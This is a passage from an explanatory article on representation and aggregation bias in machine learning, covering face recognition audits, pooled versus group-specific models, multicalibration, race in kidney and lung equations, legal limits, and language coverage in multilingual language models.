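In the third task, a model predicted ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews, 18% of them of books by women. The mean squared error was 0.224 for male authors and 0.358 for female authors. Adding reviews in the same proportions lowered both errors but left a gap. The team then kept 1,939 reviews of men's books and increased the number of reviews of women's books from a tenth of that number until the two were equal. The error for female authors fell far below that for male authors, and the team concluded that collecting more reviews of women's books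 might eliminate the gap.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The original training set already contained about 1,900 reviews of women's books, so the final training set differed mainly in having far fewer reviews of men's books. If removing those reviews lowered the error for women's books, one rule may not have fit both groups well, which would suggest aggregation bias. The team also used a different type of model in this experiment, which could explain some of the improvement. And the fitted curves implied an error of about 0.001 with unlimited data, which is implausibly low for something as personal as a book rating.

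In preliminary trials, Chen and colleagues also fitted a separate classifier to each group, and error rates rose for both groups. They attribute this to the smaller samples. The result suggests that pooling the data helped more than using separate rules would have. It does not suggest that the same rule applied to both groups, because the pooled model had more examples to learn from.

### Gaps that neither bias explains

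A model's error rates can differ between groups even when it has enough data on each group and its rule fits them all. Suppose 95% of loan applicants with high incomes repay, compared with 60% of those with low incomes, and this is true in both groups. The best prediction for every applicant is repayment, which is wrong for 5% of high earners and 40% of low earners. If 80% of group A but only 20% of group B have high incomes, the error rates are 12% for A and 33% for B.

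Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, analysed six ways in which groups can differ. In each, even the best possible model could perform better for some groups than for others. They recommend supplementing a comparison of groups with a weighted one. For the loan model, the developer would weight the whole population so that 20% have high incomes, as in group B. The weighted error rate is 33%, the same as B's, so the difference in incomes explains the gap. If B's error rate were higher than the weighted rate, people with the same income would be repaying at different rates in the two groups.

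The weighted comparison can hide representation bias. If a model performed badly on low earners because its training data contained too few of them, it would do so in both groups, and the weighting would again attribute the whole gap to income. Pfohl and colleagues warn that the method cannot separate errors caused by poor fit from errors that no model could avoid.

Their analysis also shows that group labels can be useful even when a condition looks the same in every group. Suppose a test detects 90% of ill people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in both groups. If half of group A and a tenth of group B are ill, 90% of positive results are correct in A but only 50% in B. The conditional distribution of illness given the test result differs because the disease is more common in A, so a model that ignores group membership will misjudge the risk in at least one group.

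In experiments with American census data, Pfohl and colleagues found that adding race and ethnicity as inputs improved predictions of who had public health insurance for nearly every group. The improvement was small for income predictions, where differences in the other inputs explained more of the gaps between groups. But among people recorded as "Other", the income model's scores did not match actual incomes. Fitting separate models for each group corrected this, but adding the label to a single model did not. The team suggests the single model may have learned too little about this group because the group was small, which would mean both biases contributed.

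If people record labels differently in each group, the result can look like aggregation bias in all five tests. Suresh and Guttag describe factories that differ in how strictly they monitor workers' mistakes. Suppose workers at two sites make mistakes on 10% of jobs, but inspectors catch 90% of them at one site and 45% at the other. The records show mistakes on 9% and 4.5% of jobs. A model that uses the site as an input will predict the records better, but its predictions will be unfair to workers at the stricter site. To detect the problem, someone has to check a sample of jobs from both sites in the same way.

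A model that is too simple can also appear to have aggregation bias even when the same rule holds for every group. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a boundary that is more complex in the region where one group's members are concentrated. As a numerical example, suppose the outcome is exactly X² for everyone. Half of group A have X = 0 and half have X = 1, while group B is split equally between X = 2 and X = 3. The table shows the mean squared errors.

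| Model | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line, 90% of data from A | 0.47 | 3.16 |
| One straight line, 50% of data from A | 1 | 1 |
| A separate straight line for each group | 0 | 0 |
| One curve that includes X² | 0 | 0 |

The separate lines remove all the error, so a test for group interactions would wrongly suggest that the groups need different rules. A single curve fits the data equally well without using group membership. A developer should therefore repeat the third and fourth tests with a more flexible model before drawing conclusions from them.

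All these tests can fail if the data are a skewed sample of the target population. Pfohl and colleagues show that a model can be the best possible for each group in the sample and still be wrong for the target population, if selection into the sample depended on both the outcome and either the inputs or group membership. A hospital's records, for example, may include nearly everyone with a serious illness from one district but only the worst cases from another, and no test on those records alone can reveal the difference.

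### Gender Shades: a measured gap with an inferred cause

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) documents a well-known example of unequal error in three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. The study tested them on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined the skin types. The table shows the share of each group that the systems misclassified.

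| System | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Overall accuracy of between 87.9% and 93.7% concealed these differences. They are too large to be due to chance, since with about 270 darker-skinned women, IBM's 34.7% error rate for that group has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

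Differences in photograph quality do not fully explain the gap. The photographs from South Africa were consistent in lighting and pose, and included people with a wide range of skin types. The IBM and Face++ systems still misclassified between 33% and 36% of darker-skinned South African women, and Microsoft's system misclassified 24%. None misclassified any lighter-skinned South African women, but the photographs included only about 27 such women, so the true error rate could be as high as 10%.

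The study did not establish the cause. The companies' documentation did not describe their training data, so outsiders could not count the darker-skinned women in it. Buolamwini and Gebru found that 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in two public benchmarks had lighter skin. But none of the companies reported results on such benchmarks, so even the idea that unrepresentative benchmarks hid the problem from them is an inference.

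Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be correlated with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were less common in the training data, which would be representation bias. Face++ misclassified only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, which supports their view that skin colour alone is not responsible for the errors. It also misclassified far more women than men overall (21.3% versus 0.7%), so a threshold that favoured "male" may have contributed. To test these explanations, the companies would have to adjust the threshold and retrain their systems on different mixes of faces.

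### Face recognition since 2019

Classifying a face by gender is a different task from face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, complains in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that people often cite the gender results as evidence about recognition. The group is right that the tasks differ, but later tests found demographic gaps in recognition too.

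In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a large study of two kinds of error in face recognition. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and a false positive is a match between photographs of different people. Most algorithms had more false positives for women than for men, and more for East Asian and African people than for Eastern Europeans. Patrick Grother, the study's main author, said that it did not explore the causes, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. A follow-up in 2022 found smaller gaps, though Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that the size of the improvement was hard to measure.

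Some systems still have large gaps in error rates between groups. The main example in *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a June 2026 presentation, is a March 2023 algorithm that used one threshold for everyone. It wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. The gap varies greatly between algorithms, so these figures do not describe face recognition in general.

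NIST's summary of the tests, *FRTE Demographics*, suggests different causes for false negatives and false positives. False negatives depend strongly on photo quality, and a camera that underexposes dark skin can cause a gap between groups. False positive rates differ between groups even when the photos are good, because an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from some groups. According to the summary, under-representation in the training data can cause this.

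Grother points out that some Chinese algorithms have low false positive rates on Chinese faces. This fits representation bias, since Chinese developers probably train on more Chinese faces, but developers also differ in other ways. NIST tests the algorithms as black boxes, so it cannot vary the training data and measure the effect.

The false positives also resemble aggregation bias. If two different people tend to get higher similarity scores in one group, the same score is weaker evidence of a match in that group, but a single threshold treats it as equally strong evidence in every group. Raising the threshold for that group would reduce its false positives but increase its false negatives. If a shortage of training faces caused the difference in scores, training on more varied faces could reduce both kinds of error.

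### Choosing the groups

The groups that reveal a performance gap may not be the right ones to use in fixing it. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a later finding that helps explain why Weng and colleagues could not close the gap between men and women in chest X-rays by changing the mix of training data. Men and women differed in how often their X-rays showed chest drains and wires from heart monitors, which the model used as shortcuts. When researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the model performed equally well for both sexes.

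Alloula and colleagues reproduced this situation in four datasets of digits, X-rays, celebrity photographs and online comments. In the X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut was a pacemaker. The shortcut gave the right answer for 95% of the training examples of one sex and 80% of the other, but was useless in the test data. The team then applied four methods for reducing bias, each with many different definitions of the groups.

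Using the groups that showed the gap, such as the two sexes, made overall performance worse than ordinary training in 10 of 16 experiments and had no effect in four. The table shows average accuracy on the groups that had the original gap for two of the methods, resampling and group DRO.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy on the worse-off group | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
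| Sex, or its equivalent | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Shortcut, label and sex | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

Weighting the sexes differently could not remove the shortcut, because it was right for at least 80% of each sex and would still help the model on any mixture of the two. If the groups are based on the shortcut and the label, the developer can give more weight to the cases where the shortcut fails, so the model has to learn something else. The results changed little when up to about 10% of these group labels were wrong, and dividing the groups more finely did little harm.

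The study covers only shortcuts, and Alloula and colleagues leave under-representation and differences in how a condition appears for future work. Still, it is a reason for developers to run the diagnostic tests on several groupings, including ones based on equipment, image type or treatment, before they collect data or change the model for the group with the highest error. They should then check the result on the original groups, because a fix based on chest drains still has to work for both men and women.

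## Separate models for separate groups: arguments and evidence

If one rule fits two groups badly, a developer can give each group its own rule, either by training separate models or by letting some parameters of one model differ by group. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. The groups need different rules, even with sound labels and a sufficiently flexible model.
2. Group membership carries information about the outcome that the other inputs lack.
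3. There are enough data to learn each group's rule.
4. Using group membership for this decision is justified.

### Do the groups need different rules?

A gap in error rates does not establish the first premise. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two groups follow different rules, but one flexible model can fit both. Suppose the first group's inputs cluster around −5, and its outcomes are positive above −5. The second group's inputs cluster around 5, and its outcomes are positive below 5. Any single threshold misclassifies at least half of one group. But a single model that predicts positive outcomes between −5 and 5 is almost perfect for both groups, so separate models would add almost nothing.

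They also compared shared and separate classifiers on 40 public datasets with at least 8,000 cases per group. As their theory predicts, splitting helped a great deal in the two datasets where the groups had similar inputs but different best classifiers, and little where the best classifiers mostly agreed. Where both the inputs and the best classifiers differed, separate logistic regressions always helped noticeably, but separate decision trees sometimes helped little. This is a reason to try a more flexible shared model before splitting. But the groups were defined by arbitrary yes-or-no features, so the experiment does not show how often social groups need different classifiers.

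Another objection concerns the choice of groups. In *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017) concede that group definitions can be ambiguous and that it is unclear how far to subdivide people. For example, separate models for men and women do not help if the real difference is between older and younger women.

### Does the group label add information?

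A group label adds little if the other inputs already reveal the group. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) measured how well models could predict patients' characteristics from images of tissue. Under one training method, the average AUC was 0.82 for sex but only 0.64 for self-reported race. A flexible model could therefore learn separate rules from such images more easily for men and women than for racial groups, though whether separate rules are necessary depends on the diagnosis.

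Demographic information can also help when the task is to predict people's opinions. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026), models that used raters' demographic details better predicted how groups judged offensive text. The improvement carried over to other datasets, which suggests that the models had learned more than the quirks of one set of raters.

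Removing the group label from a model's inputs cannot correct aggregation bias, because people with the same remaining inputs must then get the same prediction even if their groups' risks differ. In *Fairness without Harm*, Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) give an example of two groups of almost equal size whose usual outcomes are opposite. Separate classifiers are wrong for 33% of each group. A pooled classifier fits the slightly larger group, so it is wrong for 33% of that group and 67% of the other. If the pooled classifier must be equally accurate for both groups, it is wrong for 50% of each.

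As an alternative, Suresh and Guttag suggest transforming the data so that one rule fits everyone, but this may also require knowing which group each person belongs to. For example, a hospital could add 0.9 points to the HbA1c readings of men with G6PD deficiency only if it knew who had the deficiency.

One objection is that a group label may predict an outcome without explaining it. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, warn that race can stand in for social conditions that affect health. A model that uses race may make inequality look like a fixed property of patients. Measuring those conditions directly would be better, but until someone does, leaving out race may make the predictions worse. Suriyakumar and colleagues would include race in a clinical model only where there is evidence that it improves performance.

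### How much data separate models need

Separate models are never less accurate than a pooled model of the same type if data is unlimited, but with limited data, their higher estimation error can outweigh their better fit to each group.

Consider again a model with one slope and a noise variance of 1. Suppose this time that the two groups' slopes differ by 0.2, and that group B supplies n examples, or 10% of the data. The pooled slope lies 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 from B's own slope, which costs B 0.18² = 0.0324 however large the sample. The pooled slope's estimation error adds about 1/(10n):

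cost to B of pooling = 0.0324 + 0.1/n

cost to B of splitting = 1/n

The two sources of error are equal when n = 0.9/0.0324, or about 28. With more than 28 examples from B, a separate slope is better for B on average. Splitting also starts to help group A at this point, when A has about 250 examples, but it helps A much less because the pooled slope was already close to A's own.

In general, splitting wins when

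n > σ²/[(1 − q)D²]

where σ² is the noise variance, q is B's share of the data and D is the difference between the slopes. Halving the difference to 0.1 raises the break-even point from 28 examples to 111.

More complex models need more data. Suppose there are 20 independent features and only one slope differs between the groups, again by 0.2. Separate models must estimate all 20 slopes twice, so the break-even point rises to about 556 examples from B. A developer who knew which slope differed could share the other 19 and would again need about 28.

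The difference between groups is hard to measure near the break-even point. With 28 examples from B and 252 from A, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.2, as large as the difference itself. The data alone would often not be enough to tell which approach is better, though the choice has little effect on average error near the break-even point.

Wang and colleagues prove limits on the gain from training separate models for each group with finite samples, but the limits are too loose for this kind of planning. For a linear classifier with 20 features and 10,000 people per group, the allowance for sampling error alone is about 87 percentage points at 95% confidence.

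### Partial pooling

A developer need not choose between one slope and two. Partial pooling estimates B's slope as a weighted average:

B's slope = w × (slope fitted to B) + (1 − w) × (slope fitted to A)

If v_A and v_B are the variances of the two fitted slopes, the weight that minimises B's expected error is

w = (D² + v_A)/(D² + v_A + v_B)

The weight on B's own data rises as B's sample grows or as the groups' rules diverge. The table shows B's excess error when the slopes differ by 0.2.

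| Examples from B | Pooled | Separate | Partially pooled | Weight on B's own slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.042 | 0.100 | 0.034 | 0.34 |
| 28 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.020 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.033 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.98 |

Partial pooling helps most near the break-even point, where it almost halves the error. These figures assume that the developer knows D. In practice, a hierarchical model estimates the typical difference from the spread of slopes across many groups, then uses that estimate to set how strongly it pulls each group's slope towards the rest.

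This can harm an unusual group. If B's slope differs by 1 but the developer assumes 0.2, the partially pooled error with 28 examples is about 0.21, six times the error of a separate model. Comparing errors on held-out data from B can reveal such a mistake if B has enough people for a reliable test.

Dwork and colleagues apply the same idea to classifiers. To train a classifier for one group, their method also uses examples from everyone else, but multiplies the loss on each of those examples by a weight θ between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 gives a fully separate model, and a weight of 1 counts everybody equally. In the slope example with 28 people from B, the best weight is about 0.09, so 11 people from A count for about as much as one from B.

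Their theory chooses θ by minimising an upper bound on the group's error. It assumes that the advantage of one classifier over another differs between groups by at most Δ. The method ignores the other groups' data once the target group has at least

n = (2/Δ²) × ln(2|C|/δ)

examples, where |C| is the number of candidate classifiers and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. With 1,000 candidates, a 5% chance of failure and Δ = 0.1, this is about 2,100 people. Developers rarely know Δ, so in the experiments the team chose θ by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest.

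The full procedure, which they call decoupling, also lets a developer balance accuracy against other aims:

1. For each group, train several classifiers that give different numbers of positive decisions.
2. Estimate each classifier's error on its own group.
3. Try every combination of one classifier per group, and choose the one with the lowest joint loss, a score that can include both errors and differences between groups.

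Minimizing a poorly chosen joint loss can harm one group without helping the other. Suppose the loss is 0.4 times the sum of two groups' error rates plus 0.6 times the gap between them. Error rates of 10% and 30% give a loss of 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28. Raising the first group's error rate to 30% lowers the loss to 0.24. Dwork and colleagues show that this can happen whenever the weight on the gap exceeds one half.

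They tested the method with linear regression on 45 public datasets, again using arbitrary features as groups. Decoupling with shared data reduced the loss on many datasets and increased it on fewer. Without shared data, separate models often did worse than one model that took group membership as an input. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' preliminary trial, in which separate classifiers raised error for every group.

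Multitask learning, which Suresh and Guttag suggest for aggregation bias, shares a representation across groups instead of individual slopes. For example, a neural network can use the same early layers for everyone and a separate final layer for each group. If the shared layers reduce an image to 100 numbers, each group's final layer has only about 101 parameters to learn for a yes-or-no prediction. But the shared layers learn mostly from the largest group, so they may discard details that matter only in a smaller one. The smaller group's final layer can't recover those details.

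### Checking that no group loses

Group-specific models can improve average accuracy and still make some groups worse off. Ustun and colleagues propose two conditions to prevent this. Each group's model must be at least as accurate for that group as the pooled model ("rationality") and as any other group's model ("envy-freeness"). If either condition fails for a group, its members would on average get better predictions by withholding or misreporting their membership.

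These conditions must hold for new people as well as for the training data. Ustun and colleagues prove that a sample of roughly 64 ln|H|/ε² people per group is sufficient, where |H| is the number of candidate classifiers and ε is the smallest advantage in training that any group's classifier has over the alternatives. With 1,000 candidates and an advantage of ten percentage points, the bound is more than 44,000 people per group. Smaller samples may be enough in practice, but an advantage is hard to guarantee in advance.

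Their algorithm therefore splits the population gradually. It starts with one model, divides people by an attribute such as sex, and may then divide some of the resulting groups again. It favours splits that seem least likely to break the two conditions. It then tests each stage on held-out data, discards the stages that fail, and picks the remaining one with the lowest error for the worst-off group. Two small groups may share a model even though larger groups have their own.

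The table compares this method with separate logistic regressions for each group. A violation is a statistically significant failure of either condition on test data. The gain is the largest improvement any group gets over a pooled model.

| Task | Groups | Violations, separate for every group | Violations, gradual splitting | Largest gain, separate for every group | Largest gain, gradual splitting |
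|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 1 | 0 | 17.6 points | 10.0 points |
| Sleep apnoea | 6 | 0 | 0 | 13.7 points | 30.8 points |
| Rearrest | 6 | 3 | 0 | 11.5 points | 2.2 points |
| Lung cancer | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 point | 2.8 points |
| Violent crime | 6 | 0 | 0 | 13.6 points | 14.4 points |

The test found no violations with the gradual method, but that method also used a different training procedure, which directly minimised the number of wrong answers. When the team paired gradual splitting with ordinary logistic regression, violations appeared on four of the five datasets. The test also assumes no harm until the data show otherwise, so it can miss harm to a small group.

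Suriyakumar and colleagues apply both conditions to any model that uses group membership, including one that simply takes it as an input. A developer can check rationality by training a second model without group membership and comparing the two on each group. In a sleep apnoea dataset, adding age and sex lowered training error from 20.4% to 19.4% overall, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

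They trace some of this harm to models that adjust for each attribute separately. Suppose young people and women each have a higher risk than others, but young women do not. A model that adds one amount for being young and another for being female will overestimate young women's risk. In their invented example, adding age and sex to a model cuts total errors from 50 to 24, but all 24 remaining errors involve young women whom the simpler model had classified correctly.

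A separate model for each combination of attributes avoids that problem but may have too few examples. The table shows how many percentage points separate logistic regressions changed test error by in six clinical datasets. Positive numbers are improvements.

| Dataset | Patients | Overall | Best-off group | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 181 | 2.6 | 10.6 | −8.4 |
| Sleep apnoea | 1,152 | 7.0 | 21.7 | −7.8 |
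| Cardiac patients, eICU | 1,341 | −0.9 | 13.0 | −8.6 |
| Cardiac patients, MIMIC | 5,289 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Intensive care, by HIV status and age | 7,797 | 0.4 | 3.5 | −23.3 |
| Hospital mortality | 25,366 | 3.2 | 20.8 | −0.6 |

The harm was small in the largest dataset, but a dataset's total size does not reliably predict harm. The worst result came from a dataset of nearly 8,000 patients, probably because few of them were HIV-positive. No single way of using the labels avoided harm in every dataset, and Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that checking for harm is the most reliable approach.

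However, a check may be inconclusive. Suppose two models give different answers for 10% of a group. With 100 people from that group in the test set, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 3 percentage points, too large to detect a gain of 2 points. Reducing the margin of error to 2 points would take about 960 people. In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) prove a general limit on such checks and find real datasets in which no test could reliably show whether every group benefits.

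They also prove that adding personal information can make a model's predictions harder to explain for some groups without changing its accuracy, so accuracy tests alone would miss this harm.

### Multicalibration

Developers can also keep one model and correct its predictions for each group. A model is calibrated if, among people given a risk of 20%, about 20% have the outcome. Multicalibration requires this to hold approximately within every group in a large collection, including overlapping groups such as women, people over 60 and women over 60. A typical algorithm looks for a group and a range of scores where predictions are too high or too low, corrects those predictions, and repeats until no large discrepancy remains.

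*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that a single model can be calibrated for every group in any collection of sufficiently large groups. The model need be only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. Measuring calibration by subgroup can also reveal problems that overall calibration hides. On two standard datasets, *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) found significantly larger calibration errors across subgroups than overall in most cases, but the subgroup measures were mostly noise unless they were adjusted for it.

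Multicalibration can fully correct the earlier example in which a pooled model predicts 1.1X but B's average outcome is 2X. When the model predicts 2.2 for members of B, their average outcome is 4, and the algorithm can learn the corresponding correction at every score. It cannot fully correct the model if A's outcomes depend on one feature and B's on another. A score based mainly on A's feature does little to identify which members of B are at risk, so correcting it would make B's predictions right on average but not very informative.

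The evidence on how much multicalibration helps is mixed. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does not need a list of protected groups and is now part of hundreds of models in use at Meta. It reports that the method often improved other measures of performance too. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Hansen and colleagues that multicalibration had limited effect on tabular data, and so also tests its method on text and images.

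### Race in kidney and lung equations

The main dispute over group-specific rules concerns equations in everyday medical use. Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product, mainly from muscle, that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. An equation introduced in 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had better kidney function on average than others with the same creatinine, age and sex.

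The multiplier could affect treatment. In the United States, patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. A Black patient with an estimate of 18 before the multiplier would have qualified, but the multiplier raised the estimate to 20.9, which was too high to qualify.

In 2021, Lesley Inker and colleagues published a new equation fitted without race and compared several equations with direct measurements of kidney function. The table shows the median error in the same units.

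| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 equation, multiplier dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 equation, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The 2021 results match what the theory of aggregation bias predicts when two groups must share one rule. The new equation's estimates fall between those that would suit each group, and the difference between the groups' median errors grows from 3.2 to 7.5 units. For Black participants, the median error is about the same size as before but in the opposite direction.

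Overestimating kidney function can delay diagnosis, specialist care and a transplant, while underestimating it can lead doctors to reduce a drug dose unnecessarily or reject a healthy kidney donor. James Diao and colleagues estimated in 2021 that dropping the multiplier would raise the share of Black American adults classed as having chronic kidney disease from 14.9% to 18.4%. The refitted 2021 equation has a smaller effect. After the US transplant network stopped using race to estimate kidney function, it corrected past waiting times. By March 2024, it had credited more than 14,000 Black patients with an average of about two more years of waiting time.

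Lung tests raise a similar problem. Doctors compare the volume of air a person can breathe out with the volume expected for someone of the same age, height and sex. Earlier equations for the expected volume also used race and gave lower values for Black people. If the expected volume is 4 litres for a White person and 3.5 litres for a Black person, a result of 2.8 litres is 70% of the expected volume for the White person and 80% for the Black person. The race-neutral GLI Global equations of 2022 instead use a single average across populations, weighted so that the largest samples do not dominate.

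Diao and colleagues estimated in 2024 that switching to the new equations could change whether 12.5 million Americans are classed as having impaired breathing. Impairment without airway obstruction would become 141% more common among Black people and 69% less common among White people. Annual disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for White veterans. The old and new equations were about equally good at predicting symptoms, later illness and death, so the change mainly affected who crossed a threshold.

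Supporters of removing race argue that it is a social category and a poor guide to an individual's muscle mass or lung size. A single label also covers people with very different ancestry. In lung tests, lower average volumes may partly reflect poverty or polluted air, and treating those volumes as normal could hide lung damage. Supporters also argue that a small gain in average accuracy does not justify delaying treatment for patients who already face barriers to care.

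Other researchers find that removing race from a model can worsen predictions for the people its removal is meant to protect. Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson (2024) studied the risk of bowel cancer. Recorded family history was less informative for Black patients than for White patients. A model that included race fitted the data better and placed more Black patients in the high-risk group, which could give more of them access to screening. Cornelis and colleagues also note that models of heart disease risk often perform better when they include race or sex.

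But including race does not guarantee a benefit. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested a model that predicted deaths among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury. Adding race and sex reduced the overall error rate by 1.4 percentage points, but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men whose race was recorded as "other". (These figures are from the paper's table; its text gives a slightly different range of effects.) Men in the "other" group would have received better predictions by reporting a different race. Using the model without race and sex for the groups whose error rates rose would remove this harm.

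Better predictions may also change few decisions. Madison Coots and colleagues found that leaving out race made several disease-risk models systematically wrong for some racial groups, but that the benefit of including it was small. Most patients would receive the same recommendation either way. The rest had risks close to the treatment threshold, where the benefits and drawbacks of treatment nearly balance.

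The kidney results suggest that a second blood test can reduce the conflict. Equations that combined creatinine with cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle, were more accurate than the new creatinine equation and had smaller differences between racial groups, without using race. When the second test is available, it is a better remedy than a racial multiplier or a compromise between groups. When it is not, removing race means choosing which errors are more acceptable, and that choice should be judged by its effects on diagnosis and treatment.

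### Legal limits on group labels

A group-specific model may be unlawful even if it is more accurate. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A hiring system with a separate threshold for women would fall under this ban.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other characteristics, but it lets them use age in a statistically sound scoring system as long as they do not count old age against an applicant. A lender therefore has more freedom to fit different rules by age than by race.

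American health law has no general ban on using race or sex in clinical models. A federal rule issued in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act required health providers that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts, by May 2025, to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule did not require providers to remove these variables, so a hospital could keep one that it had good reason to use.

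In the European Union, data protection and anti-discrimination law impose separate requirements. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health and certain other characteristics unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the provision of health care. Sex and age are not among these characteristics, but other laws can still forbid their use in a decision. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums, even though the exemption required accurate statistics to support the difference. The AI Act's exception for detecting and correcting bias does not make it lawful to treat people differently by ethnicity when the model is in use.

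Developers can sometimes use group labels in training but not in decisions. Wang and colleagues used group membership to find the shared classifier with the lowest error for the worse-off group, and the classifier did not need group membership to make predictions. This approach may reduce legal risk, although training on sensitive data still needs a legal basis. The classifier is also still limited by having to apply one rule to every group.

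Some methods, such as the one in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025), infer groups and train separate classifiers for them without recorded demographic labels. Leaving out these labels does not by itself make the system lawful, because a court may still ask whether it discriminates if the inferred groups closely match ethnicity or sex.

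## Language models: under-represented speakers and averaged preferences

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a collection of web pages, books and other writing. Developers then adjust its behaviour, often using people's ratings of its answers. Representation bias can enter at both stages, because most of the text is in a few languages and some people contribute few of the ratings. Aggregation bias is easiest to see in the ratings, because developers usually fit a single score to the ratings of people who want different things.

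### A language's share of the training text

Outsiders usually have to estimate how much text in each language a model has learned from. One method, used in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026), is to have the model generate 100,000 sequences of text and count how many are in each language. This assumes that the output has the same mix of languages as the training data. Another method is to use each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. English makes up 41% of it, German 6%, Korean 0.8% and Fijian about 0.0001%.

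In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) compared these shares with the performance of 53 models in 30 languages. Each model translated the same English sentences into another language and back again. Three language models then rated, from 1 to 5, how much of the original meaning remained. The correlation between a language's score and the logarithm of its share was 0.86. A rise from 0.001% to 0.01% of the web therefore goes with about the same gain in score as a rise from 1% to 10%. The penalty for languages with little text has shrunk in newer models, up to those released in June 2026.

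The correlation does not prove that a shortage of text causes the low scores. Languages with little text may also be harder to translate from English, and the benchmark cannot separate the two effects. Companies invest unequally in later training too. Korean and Arabic have smaller shares of Common Crawl than Czech and Indonesian, but Burkert and colleagues place them in the top tier because every major developer gives them special attention. The benchmark leaves out languages without a settled written standard, such as Kurdish, so it provides little evidence about speakers of contested or fragmented varieties.

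Other tests show a similar pattern. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), African languages had the lowest average results in all three models compared, though the report only hypothesizes that under-representation explains part of the gap. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) found that three models answered questions about a language more accurately when the language had a larger digital presence. The largest of the three, GPT-4o, had its clearest advantage in well-resourced languages, so a larger model did not remove the gap.

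Training models on different data mixes gives better evidence about cause. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages. They fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, the short pieces of text a model processes, and varied the share of English from 0% to 100%. The average loss on the other languages stayed fairly stable until English reached about 40%, then rose.

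They then fixed the non-English text at 90 billion tokens and added up to 135 billion tokens of English. Performance in the other languages hardly fell, even when English made up 60% of the data. It had fallen in the first experiment because those languages lost some of their own text, not because English was present. These results are averages over many languages, so they could hide harm to a particular one.

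### Help and interference between languages

Even when one model learns separate rules for different languages, training on one language affects performance in others because they share the model's parameters. Researchers call this effect transfer when it improves performance and interference when it reduces performance.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied both effects in 774 training runs. They recorded the loss that a model reached after 42 billion tokens in one target language. They then asked how many tokens, T, a model needed to reach the same loss if half its text was in the target language and half in another. If the second language made no difference, the model would need 84 billion tokens, so the transfer score is

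score = (84 billion − T) / 42 billion

A model that needed only 63 billion tokens would score 0.5, and one that needed 105 billion would score −0.5. The team measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results.

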